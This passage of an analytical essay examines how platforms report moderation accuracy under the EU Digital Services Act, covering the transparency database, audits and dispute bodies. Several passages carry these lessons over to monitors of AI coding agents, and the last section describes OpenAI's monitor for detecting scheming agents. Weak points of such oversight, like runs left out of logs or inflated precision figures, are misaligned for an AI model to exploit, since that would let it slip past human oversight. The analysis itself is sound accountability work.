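For YouTube's user content this is 0.0108 / 0.9987, or about 1.1%. In a million test items, roughly 10,800 would break the rules. The system would catch 16 of them and raise two or three false alarms. Its accuracy of 98.92% would then be the same as that of a system that never flagged anything.

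The next table gives the result for every row. Its last column is the accuracy a platform could get on the same test set without a classifier, by treating every item as harmless or every item as violating, whichever is more accurate.

| Platform | Implied share of violating items | Accuracy without a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | About 1% or less | 99% or more |
| Instagram | Under 2% | More than 98% |
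| LinkedIn | About 7% | About 93% |
| Pinterest | About 74% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | About 145% (impossible) | None |
| TikTok | About 96% | About 96% |
| X | About 75% | About 75% |
| YouTube | About 1.1% | About 98.9% |
| YouTube (ads) | About 59% | About 59% |

Some of these figures are rough. Facebook and Instagram appear to have rounded to whole percentages, so an accuracy of 100% could be anything from 99.5% upwards. The same rounding would put LinkedIn's share anywhere between about 3% and 11%. But rounding cannot explain the gap between 1% and 96%. Either the platforms tested their systems on very different kinds of material, or at least some of them did not calculate all three of their figures on the same set.

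Snapchat reported 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy, and rounding can't explain this mismatch either. At that recall and precision, a system that catches 95 violations misses 5 and raises about 6 false alarms. That makes 11 errors among at least 106 items, so accuracy can't be below about 90%.

An obvious explanation is that Snap averaged over several classifiers or countries, but ordinary averaging can't produce these figures. On any test set, false alarms are at most a share 1 − *p* of all items, and misses are at most a share 1 − *r*. It follows that:

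*A* ≥ *p* + *r* − 1

For Snapchat, the right-hand side is 89%. This limit only adds and subtracts the figures, so it also holds for averages, as long as all three use the same weights. Snap must therefore have used different samples, weights or definitions for different indicators, unless one of the figures is wrong. Its note about countries and languages explains the breakdown but not the overall figures.

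**TikTok.** If 96% of the test items broke the rules, TikTok would have had a higher accuracy by treating every item as a violation than it had with its own systems. That would be a strange test of a classifier, but an expected one if most of the items were content TikTok had already acted against. A press account, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, supports this reading. It reports TikTok as saying that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that the company later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. These percentages are identical to TikTok's recall and precision.

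If they are the same figures, TikTok's "recall" is probably the share of known violations that automation handled. Like Facebook's proactive rate, it would leave out violations that nobody found, even though recall is supposed to count them.

**YouTube.** A recall of 0.15% is hard to believe, given that Google says automated systems are the first to detect the vast majority of the content it acts against on YouTube. Two details suggest that YouTube may have reported something like the share of views going to rule-breaking videos instead. Trujillo and colleagues note that YouTube gave ranges rather than single values in this part of its report, and Google's previous report used that share in place of an accuracy figure for YouTube, most recently 0.14–0.15%. This is a guess, because the match in size is the only evidence and the earlier figure covered a different period. If it is right, the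 implied base rate of 1.1% is meaningless too, because one of the three inputs isn't a recall.

The Facebook and Instagram rows are consistent with tests on something like ordinary content, in which few items break the rules. Accuracy is not very informative when violations are that rare, and Facebook's rounds to a perfect score even though it misses 48% of them. A recall of 52% would be far above the leaked estimates for hate speech in 2021, but those covered one policy area and an earlier period, and may have used a different definition.

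Facebook's system could therefore be better than TikTok's, even though its reported recall is 52% and TikTok's is 93.8%. A company that searches thoroughly for violations its classifier missed will find more of them, and so report lower recall, than a company that counts only the violations it already knows about. As long as the template accepts both figures in the same row, companies benefit from testing less thoroughly.

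Precision is no easier to compare, because it rises with the base rate, the share of items that break the rules. X's figures imply a test set with a base rate of about 75% and a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. If the same system screened posts with a base rate of 1%, its precision would fall from 99.8% to about 63%. The base rate for a monitor of AI agents is much lower than 1%, so precision measured on a test set full of synthetic attacks would overstate the precision reviewers see by even more.

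### What a template must fix besides its columns

Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the template standardised the reports' structure more successfully than their meaning. They ask for stricter definitions and for software that checks each file before publication. Such software should test more than the format. Snapchat's figures are all valid numbers between 0 and 1, so a format check would accept them. Checking that accuracy is at least precision plus recall minus 1 would reveal the problem.

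The Commission could presumably make these changes without reopening the Digital Services Act, because it adopted the regulation itself after consulting the Digital Services Committee. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a second round of platform reports, published in August 2026. The Commission met platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss the reports, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

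The most useful change would be to name the test set and require the counts behind the percentages. A platform would report how many items in one stated sample its system flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, missed and correctly left alone. Anyone could then calculate all three indicators and the base rate, and estimate the uncertainty. No single set of counts could produce a row like Snapchat's. For an agent monitor, the developer would also have to report real runs and synthetic attacks separately, because combining them would give a base rate that reflects only how many attacks the testers wrote.

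The counts mean little without the sampling method. Google's random sample for Maps works because errors there are common, at around one decision in eight. Where violations are rare, a sensible tester will pick more items that look suspicious, and must then weight the results to represent the full set. Suppose a tester reviews all 1,000 flagged items and finds 500 violations, then reviews 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged items and finds 5. The raw totals give a recall of 500 out of 505, or 99%. But each miss in the sample represents 99 in the full set, which makes about 495 misses and a recall of about 50%. The template would accept either figure.

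A report also has to state what unit it counts. The regulation refers to the accuracy of "measures", meaning actions the platform took, but a miss is a case where it took no action. Google counted contributions on Maps and views on YouTube, and a single popular video can dominate a figure based on views. For agents, the unit can be either an action or a whole run. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. It would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless runs with ten actions, but 63% of those with 1,000. A developer could therefore truthfully publish a false-positive rate of 0.1% for a monitor that interrupts most long runs.

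Finally, measuring accuracy requires someone to decide what the right answer was. Google says it treats the human evaluation as the truth, but it does not identify the evaluators in its account of Maps. It counted no moderators working in Maltese on Maps for the same period, although it notes that moderators may use translation tools. Readers can't tell how much of the low accuracy for Maltese comes from the classifier and how much from the people checking it.

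Judges' mistakes distort the figures most when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items break the rules, and a system catches 80 of them with no false alarms. If the judges recognise every real violation but also mislabel 2% of the harmless items, they will count 298 violations, and the system's measured recall will be 27% instead of 80%. Judges' errors can also raise both precision and recall, because judges who can see the system's verdict may simply agree with it. The template lets platforms report on the accuracy of their human reviewers, but it should require them to say who the judges were, whether they saw the automated verdict, and how often they disagreed with each other.

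## The European Union's database of moderation decisions compared with platform reports

The totals in a platform's transparency report can be wrong or incomplete without looking odd. The Digital Services Act gives outsiders a second set of figures to compare them with. Article 17 requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's content to send the user a statement of reasons. Under Article 24(5), the platform must also file the statement, without personal data, in the DSA Transparency Database, a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. According to the Commission, by September 2026 the database held about 3.8 billion records from the previous 180 days, filed by 367 platforms.

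Each record describes one decision. The platform must give the ground (illegal content or a breach of its own terms), the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative. It also enters the date of the post and the date the restriction began, and the database adds the date of filing. These dates show how long the platform took to act and to file. Two more fields record whether detection was automated (yes or no) and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the software rejects any record that lacks a required field or reuses an identifier.

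The database does not contain the moderated content, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes, so readers can't judge whether a decision was right. A decision to leave a post up produces no record, and the database has no field for a later reversal. Nobody can calculate precision or recall from these records, but readers can use them to check a platform's counts, speed and use of automation.

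### The first 100 days

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with each platform's latest transparency report. The reports mostly covered earlier months and had no common format, so only large differences are informative.

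There were several discrepancies in the platforms' data. X filed about 466,000 records in the database over 100 days, while its own report listed 2.05 million actions over 54 days. In TikTok's report, 45% of removals, excluding ads, were automated, compared with 95% in its database records. Snapchat attributed a few hundred records to "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities appoint to report illegal content, before any authority had appointed one. Snapchat already ran its own programme with the same name, so this was probably an honest mistake.

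### 630 million records against the new template

Trujillo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 630 million records from the second half of 2025. By then, the common template had made the reports machine-readable and aligned their reporting periods. The table shows the actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These actions make up almost all records for most platforms.

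| Platform | Records in database | Actions in report | Report ÷ database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 0.99 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | About 27 |
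| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | About 29 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | About 180 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | – |

The figures in the first four rows agree to within 10%. For YouTube, Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* counts ads and user content together and gets 78.2 million actions against 51.5 million records, a ratio of 1.5. TikTok's ratio is the same, but YouTube filed almost no records for its users' videos and comments, which the combined total hides.

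The published numbers can be used to test some innocent explanations, such as that platforms label the source of a decision differently in the database and in their reports. The template counts an action as the platform's own initiative unless an official order or a notice of illegal content came first. Maynard points out that this leaves it unclear where to count an ordinary user complaint about a breach of the platform's rules. Snapchat filed 1.76 million records as responses to notices of illegal content but reported only 2,961 such actions, so it probably did label complaints in two ways. But labelling can't explain the whole gap, because Snapchat's records of every kind total 2.45 million, an eighth of the own-initiative actions in its report. Maynard takes a lower figure from that report, 11.28 million, perhaps because Snap published two versions of it, but even that is more than four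 times the number of records. LinkedIn filed 0.18 million records in total but reported 4.01 million actions.

Late filing explains little of the largest gaps. The act requires platforms to file "without undue delay", and LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period and had a median delay of 30.9 days. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in October and then caught up. A steady delay of 17.6 days would push about a tenth of TikTok's records into the next half-year, and late records from the previous half-year would roughly replace them, but the database is missing about 35% of the actions TikTok reported.

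Two other explanations are harder to rule out. A platform that closes an account might file one statement but count every post removed with it as a separate action in its report. Article 17 also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform may remove some kinds of spam without filing a statement. Either could produce a very large ratio, but the totals alone don't show whether either did.

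X's gap is different because the platform has filed records only for illegal content since the database opened. The act also requires records for breaches of a platform's own terms.

### What counts as an automated decision

Meta's first reports under the act attributed 94% of content removals on Facebook and 98% on Instagram to automation. In the database, Meta labeled no decisions on either platform "fully automated" and marked nearly all of them as partially automated. The contradiction remained two years later. The reports for the second half of 2025, as Maynard tabulates them, attribute 87% of Facebook's own-initiative actions and 80% of Instagram's to solely automated means, but the database still had no fully automated decisions from either platform.

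Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci trace this to a missing definition. The database's documentation calls a decision fully automated if "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention", but they could not find a definition of the decision-process. If it means the handling of one post, most of Meta's removals qualify. If it also includes the work of people who label training data or check samples of the system's output, none do, and probably no other platform's removals would either. They suspect that Meta used something like the broader definition, because its reports mention human reviewers who assess the accuracy of its automation.

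The template has a similar ambiguity. In the text Maynard quotes, the column heading refers to measures taken after "detection with solely automated means", but the instruction below it refers to measures taken "solely using automated means". If a classifier finds a post and a person removes it, the removal fits the heading but not the instruction.

Platforms may also differ in how they count partially automated work. If a person judges one image and software then removes 1,000 copies of it, a platform could count one manual decision and 1,000 automated ones, or 1,001 partially automated ones. A difference like this may explain why Pinterest's report attributes over 99% of own-initiative actions to solely automated means, while 99% of its database records show detection without automation and a partially automated decision.

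X's labels are harder to explain by definitions. In the first 100 days, X marked every decision as not automated and gave it the same date as the content. It did the same for nearly all its records in late 2025. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, found the same pattern in a separate analysis of 439 million records from the eight platforms. They judged X's data unreliable and left it out of their chart of delays.

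In its first report, X attributed 37% of its actions on content and 74% of its actions on accounts to automation. These figures alone don't prove the labels in X's database records wrong, because the records cover only a small set of illegal-content cases. People may have reviewed those cases while software handled the actions that X never filed.

The dates are stronger evidence. The fields record only the day, so a delay of zero means the same day. Even so, someone would have had to notice and report practically every post, and a reviewer would have had to decide on it, on the day it was posted. Either many of the labels or many of the dates are therefore wrong. X also classified 99.8% of its early records as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, which suggests that its software may have been filling some fields with default values. If the posting date was one of those fields, the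 recorded delays don't show how quickly X acted.

### Instagram's figures over four reports

In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked whether the figures in each of Instagram's first four transparency reports added up, matched the database, and were comparable from one report to the next.

In Instagram's first report, the listed categories of removed content fell 71.4 million short of the total of 76.3 million. A missing category probably explains the gap, rather than an addition error, because Instagram labelled the total as including other violations and its next report introduced a spam category with 29.6 million removals. Total removals fell to 6.8 million in the fourth report, and Sekwenz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in the reports.

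The comparison with the database used account terminations:

| Instagram report | Terminations in report | Records in database | Report minus database |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.51 million | 0.11 million | +9.40 million |
| Second | 15.36 million | 9.04 million | +6.32 million |
| Third | 17.99 million | 12.56 million | +5.43 million |
| Fourth | 18.46 million | 23.72 million | −5.26 million |

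The first row provides almost no useful comparison because the database opened only in the last days of that report's period. In the fourth row, the database count is higher than the report's, which should not happen if Instagram had only failed to file some records. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the reports refer to terminations and the database entries to account restrictions, which may include temporary suspensions. A change in how Instagram sorted the two could reverse the gap, as could a batch of late records, although Instagram usually filed within about a day in the months that Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied.

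All four reports predate the common template, so some of these problems may have been temporary. The 5% difference in Instagram's own-initiative actions in late 2025 is encouraging, but that comparison covers a different set of actions.

### Separate teams, unclear definitions or misreporting

Trujillo and colleagues rated the quality of each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X scored 4.67 for its transparency report, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest score, and 1 for its database records. Trujillo and colleagues infer that independent teams produce the report and the records. That would explain how X could publish contradictory figures without noticing, but not why the team filing the records left out most of the company's decisions.

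Unclear definitions are the best explanation for Meta's labels. The labels are nearly uniform and haven't changed in two years, and Meta itself published the figures that contradict them, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to hide its use of automation. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) offers a similar explanation for platforms' heavy use of catch-all categories. The database's categories overlap and fit some services poorly, so vague records may result partly from the form's design and not only from platforms' unwillingness to give detail. The study could not measure how much each contributes.

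Deliberate misreporting is the hardest to establish. The two sources can show that a platform's figures conflict, and they can sometimes rule out an excuse, as the total number of records does for Snapchat. Determining which figure is wrong, or what anyone intended, requires the platform's internal data. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* proposes that regulators and approved researchers use their right to request data under Article 40 of the act, reconstruct the statements of reasons from the moderated posts, and compare them with the ones the platform filed.

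That second check would also be useful where the figures agree. A platform may produce both its report and its records from the same internal log, so any decision missing from the log would be missing from both. Facebook's close match is evidence of consistent bookkeeping, but it doesn't show that the log is complete.

### Checking before publication

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci propose a fairly simple fix for the automation labels. A decision would count as fully automated if no person flagged or reviewed that particular post, account or group, regardless of any human work on building or testing the system. They would also use the same three values for detection as for decisions. The Commission revised the database in July 2025 to match the new template, but it mainly aligned categories and did not fix the automation labels.

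Definitions won't remove real differences between platforms, such as YouTube's separate reporting on ads. If the template let platforms depart from it under stated conditions, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend, software could compare YouTube's decisions about ads in the report with those in the database. A good match for ads would then no longer hide a bad match for user content.

The database already checks the format of every record it receives, but X's records show that this achieves little. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the format check on an experimental type of decision record rejected every record that lacked a required field but accepted one whose claim, rule and limits were empty. A false record passed every automatic check. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from the database, each from a different platform, and found that 18 had no free text explaining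 why the item fell under the rule. That number is only indicative, because a language model did the coding and Brandes checked it.

Trujillo and colleagues want automatic checks before publication, and these would catch more if they compared the EU database with the platforms' reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* suggests that platforms could run this comparison themselves. LinkedIn's software would have found 4.01 million actions and 0.15 million records, and the company could have corrected one figure or explained the difference. A sensible rule would require platforms to publish an explanation for any difference above a set limit, perhaps 10%. Trujillo and colleagues also suggest registering a cryptographic hash of each report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would reveal later tampering but not mistakes in the original report.

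Outsiders have limited time to repeat these comparisons. Reports must stay public for five years, but the Commission removes the daily files of records from its download page after 540 days. Under that policy, the files from early July 2025 are due for removal in late December 2026.

### An equivalent record for monitors

An AI developer could file a record of each monitor decision with an outside body in the same way. The record would identify the run and the monitor version, and give the times of the agent's action, the flag and the human review, along with the decision at each stage. The developer could keep the transcript, just as platforms keep the moderated posts. The outside body could then recount the flags and escalations in the developer's published report, calculate the share of flags that the filters discarded, and measure the delays directly. It would also notice a gap in the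 records, such as one of 36 days.

The label for human involvement should record a fact about each run, such as whether a person opened the transcript before the decision. Runs in which the reviewer read only an automated summary would need a separate label. Otherwise one developer would count them as human review and another would not, making their figures as hard to compare as Meta's and TikTok's.

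Platforms file records in the European database only when they act, so a direct copy of it for AI monitors would have a serious gap. A log of flags would omit runs that the monitor read and passed, as well as runs that no monitor read. For others to check coverage, the developer would have to log every run, though the entry for an unmonitored run could hold only an identifier and the system it ran on.

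The developer could still leave runs out. Brandes cites a proof that a log written only by the audited party isn't enough to establish that the log is complete. The outside body would need a second count of runs from a system that the monitoring team doesn't control, such as the usage records of the computers that run the agents. For internal agents the developer usually controls those records too, so someone independent would have to inspect them on site.

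## Outside audits and dispute bodies: checks on platforms' figures

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires every very large online platform and search engine to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including those on transparency reports and the database. The company chooses the auditor and, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes, pays for the audit.

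The act bars auditors who have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months. An auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data, systems, premises and staff, and it may not interfere with the choice of samples.

OpenAI will soon face these audits. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties. These duties apply to its public service, not to its monitoring of internal agents.

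### What an audit opinion means

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2023) sets the rules for the audits. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that this requires an auditor to state that the information is materially correct. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, an auditor only has to state that it found no evidence of a material error.

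The auditor gives one of three conclusions on each duty:

- Positive means that the company complied.
- Positive with comments means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks.
- Negative means that it did not comply.

An auditor who can't gather enough evidence gives no conclusion and must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company negative.

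This rule makes the overall opinion rather uninformative. In the second round of audits, in 2025, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions, according to the magazine Compact (2026). KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, counts only 6% of opinions in that round as negative, down from 11% the year before. Both figures can be right only if KPMG counted the conclusions on individual duties rather than overall opinions.

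An auditor can give a negative opinion without finding a breach. The accounting firm BDO gave X a negative opinion in 2025 because it could not test ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. BDO wrote that without those provisions, the opinion would have been positive with comments.

Auditors also set a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change their conclusion. If the threshold for a count were 5%, a platform could leave out 4 million of 100 million removals and still pass. The regulation sets no thresholds. It also lets the company influence the test, because the auditor bases the audit criteria on benchmarks the company supplies and uses to judge its own compliance. Zornetta quotes a critic who compares this to giving the auditors an "answer key" for marking the company's homework.

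Platforms must confirm receipt of a notice of illegal content "without undue delay". BDO's audit criteria for X defined undue delay as more than seven days, although X sends the confirmation automatically. Publishing such benchmarks at least lets outsiders object to them, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the benchmarks among the few useful disclosures from the first round of audits.

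### How X's missing error rates disappeared from view

X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting for its first audit, which covered August 2023 to August 2024. FTI's report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), gives a negative conclusion on Article 15(1), the general duty to publish transparency reports, partly because X had left out the possible error rates of its automated systems and the safeguards on them, and had not broken down users' complaints by reason.

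FTI based this conclusion on X's public reports and internal documents, written answers, staff interviews and a live demonstration. It learned that employees pulled the data by hand whenever a report was due. It was satisfied that X then reviewed the data properly, but it describes no attempt to recalculate a published figure. FTI also used its own definition of reasonable assurance, "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits, which seems easier to satisfy than the regulation's definition.

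FTI found that the report lacked an error rate, which any reader could have seen without special access. The next step should have been to close that gap, but FTI's recommendation didn't mention error rates. It asked X only to describe its automated systems, their purposes and their safeguards.

A company has one month to respond to its auditor's recommendations and may decline them if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X promised to add details about automation and safeguards to its next transparency report by the end of 2024, but it too did not mention error rates.

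X then replaced FTI with BDO. The second audit, published by X (2025), covers August 2024 to June 2025 and gives a positive conclusion on Article 15(1). BDO based this conclusion on 11 procedures: one inquiry and ten inspections of X's website or published report, mostly to confirm that the report contained a required item. None of the 11 mentions accuracy or error rates, although X must publish them and BDO quotes that requirement in full at the top of the same entry. BDO applied no materiality threshold to this duty "given the nature of this obligation", but a threshold would have made no difference because none of the procedures compared a published number with X's data.

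X had promised to fix the breakdown of complaints, and BDO found the breakdown in the new report, so the change from negative to positive doesn't prove that BDO was more lenient. But nothing in BDO's list shows that X had supplied the missing error rates. X published accuracy, precision and recall for the second half of 2025, when the Commission's template had rows for them. This suggests that a specific row in a form was more effective than two audits of a general duty.

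### The other social media platforms

Zornetta compared the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. The table shows the conclusions for the eight largest social media platforms on two duties. Article 42(2) covers the number and qualifications of moderators and the accuracy indicators for each language.

| Platform | Auditor | Article 15(1): general report | Article 42(2): staff and accuracy by language |
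|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | Partly compliant | Partly compliant |
| Instagram | EY | Partly compliant | Partly compliant |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Pinterest | EY | Compliant | Compliant |
| Snapchat | EY | Partly compliant | Partly compliant |
| TikTok | KPMG | Compliant | Compliant |
| X | FTI | Not compliant | Not compliant |
| YouTube | EY | Compliant | Partly compliant |

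Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube lacked per-language accuracy figures. Meta also reported that it had miscalculated figures about its moderators in two successive transparency reports. Booking.com left out accuracy rates for five official languages, and its auditor, Deloitte, considered the omission serious enough to stop testing that duty. Amazon organised its figures by national store instead of by language.

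Facebook and Instagram covered every official language in their reports for late 2025, while Snapchat and YouTube still did not. The audit's findings may have contributed to Meta's improvement, but the template also took effect in the meantime, so it's unclear how much came from the audit.

The auditors were less consistent in applying the general duty to publish indicators of accuracy. X is the only platform that Zornetta describes as failing Article 15(1) for missing error rates, although Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat at first described their systems only in words. EY faulted those three for other omissions, such as Meta's failure to report restrictions on users' earnings.

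KPMG found TikTok compliant with both duties, although TikTok's early error rate counted only the removals that it reversed on appeal. KPMG may have applied the law correctly, since the act doesn't define an indicator of accuracy, but its finding of compliance isn't an endorsement of the error rate.

The compliance rate in Meta's audit depends on which duties are counted. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". Zornetta's counts for Facebook and Instagram support this, with 97 duties fully met and nine partly met, or about 92% full compliance. But EY gave no verdict on another 28 duties because the Commission was investigating them. If those are included, EY confirmed full compliance with 97 of 134 duties, or about 72%. Meta's statement is accurate because it covers only duties that received a verdict, but it excludes the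 duties on which the regulator already had doubts.

### A correct calculation of the wrong thing

An auditor can check whether a company calculated a figure the way it said it did, or whether the figure measures what readers need to know. Most of the successful work in these audits is the first kind of check.

The clearest example is Deloitte's audit of Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in the transparency report, so it concluded that the company had not complied. Deloitte could not run the same check at LinkedIn because the company had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced its figures, and these were too complex for the auditors to design another test. An outsider could not have discovered either problem from the published reports.

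Facebook's voluntary 2022 assessment was of the same kind. Accountants checked its enforcement figures against Meta's own criteria but gave no opinion on how often Facebook removed harmless posts or how many harmful ones it missed.

An accountant who recounted the removals in Kissane's example would correctly confirm the 95% proactive rate, even though 1,900 of the 2,000 hateful posts stayed up. The check is still worth having because errors like the ones Facebook corrected in 2019 happen, but it doesn't protect readers from a badly chosen metric.

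A platform can calculate its figures correctly from incomplete data. Zornetta found that few auditors systematically compared a platform's transparency report with its records in the EU database. X had reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but the database contained no records that X had marked as automated. FTI still found X compliant with the duty to file those records. EY found that YouTube had filed 14% of its records later than its own benchmark of four days, but a test for late filing can't detect decisions that were never filed.

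To check an error rate properly, an auditor would have to judge some of the content again. Suppose a platform reports precision of 97%. The auditor draws 400 automated removals at random and mixes them with posts that stayed up, so that reviewers can't tell which are which. If the reviewers find that 40 of the removals were wrong, precision is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%. The published figure is then too high, even if the platform calculated it correctly from its own data. Checking recall would take a much larger sample, because violations are rare among the posts that stayed up.

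This work requires people who understand the platform's rules and languages, and accounting firms may not employ many of them. The regulation lets several organisations audit jointly, so an accounting firm could check the counts while specialists judge the content.

The same division of work would suit an audit of an agent monitor. Accountants could confirm from the logs that a monitor flagged 90 of 100 synthetic attacks. Judging whether those attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would do requires people who can design attacks. The auditor should tell readers which of these two things they checked.

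### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

There is a reasonable case for letting companies hire their own auditors. The business that creates the need for an audit pays for it, as has long been the practice in financial auditing. A contract also makes it easier to agree on access and confidentiality. The first auditors published unwelcome findings even though the companies were paying them. Deloitte, for example, found that Booking.com had failed to comply with 17 duties, and it could not reach a conclusion on another 30.

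The case against outside audits is that a company can replace an auditor it dislikes. Albert argues in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X did this. X's first-round auditor, FTI, was the only one that round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public health or civic debate. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the Commission's open investigation. It then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation, and BDO withheld them.

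Albert infers X's motive from the sequence of events, and X could have had other reasons for changing auditors. Some other European audit rules require such changes to protect independence, so a change is not suspicious in itself. But among the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Whatever X intended, other auditors could reasonably conclude that they may lose a client if they write a critical report.

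The current practice of withholding conclusions removes the outside check where there is most reason to want one. The industry group defends the practice on the grounds that the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. But an auditor's job is to report on the evidence it has, and it could state openly that the Commission may have other evidence.

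EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the companies' own processes and documents, with limited evidence of independent testing.

Independence alone would not solve this, because an auditor willing to criticise its client can still use weak tests. FTI was the most critical auditor in the first round, yet it missed the gap in X's database records. It also found that X gave outside researchers adequate access to public data, although the Commission reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary findings.

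Who selects the auditor and who writes the tests therefore seem to matter more than who pays. Companies could keep paying for the audits while the Commission assigned auditors from an approved list and set common criteria. Zornetta also recommends common criteria, and recommends requiring auditors to compare each transparency report with the database. Common criteria would also make it possible to tell whether the rise in positive conclusions, from 72% to 79% in KPMG's count, reflects better compliance or easier tests.

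The third round of reports came out in late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a searchable library their outlet built for the risk assessments and audits. The library should make it easier to compare how different auditors tested the same duty.

Embedded assessments of AI developers, in which evaluators work inside the company, raise the same question of who chooses the evaluators.

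### Disputes decided outside the platform

The audits rarely look at individual posts, but Article 21 of the act lets users take a platform's decision about a post to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, is one of these bodies. Someone whose post was removed can bring a case, and so can someone who reported a post that the platform left up. The body's decision is not binding, but the platform has to pay the fees if the user wins.

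Dispute bodies are useful to outsiders because someone independent of the platform judges whether its decision was right. They can find wrongful removals that the platform's own reviewers upheld on appeal, which would count as correct in a measure like TikTok's early error rate. They can also find some posts that the platform wrongly left up, but only if a user noticed and reported them.

The share of decisions that a dispute body overturns is not the platform's error rate, because it depends on who complains, as with appeals inside Facebook. It also depends on whether the platform sends the body the post and its reasons for removing it. If the platform does not, and the body rules for the user by default, the ruling shows that the platform failed to cooperate, not that the removal was wrong.

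Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly. Users bring 1,000 cases to a dispute body, and 600 of them concern wrongful removals. The platform sends its evidence in 500 of the cases, including 300 of the wrongful removals, and the body judges that evidence correctly.

| Cases | Decided | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the platform's evidence | 500 | 300 | 60% |
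| Without it, decided by default | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The body would truthfully report that it overturned 80% of the decisions it reviewed. It overturned 60% of the cases decided on evidence, and the platform's true error rate is 5%.

The 60% still shows that the platform was wrong more often than right in the disputes where someone examined the evidence. That would be a good reason to look at its internal appeals. A dispute body should therefore publish the two groups of cases separately and state how many complaints it received but could not decide.

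Dispute bodies also keep records that can be used to check platforms' figures. Platforms must report how many disputes users took to these bodies and how those disputes ended. X declared no activity under its main duties on outside disputes between August 2024 and June 2025, so BDO checked only how X had designed its process. An auditor could test such a statement by asking the certified bodies whether they had received any cases against X.

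An AI developer could also have outside reviewers judge individual decisions. The reviewers could draw a random sample of the flags that the developer's staff dismissed and decide each one again without seeing the first decision. Random sampling would avoid the bias that comes from relying on complaints.

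## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, a post about the monitor that oversees the coding agents its staff use. No common template existed for such a post, so OpenAI chose which figures to include, as Facebook had in its first enforcement reports.

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It read runs after they had ended, with access to everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It graded the severity of what it flagged, and OpenAI reserved the highest level for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. According to IT Brief Australia, members of the company's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed the moderate alerts.

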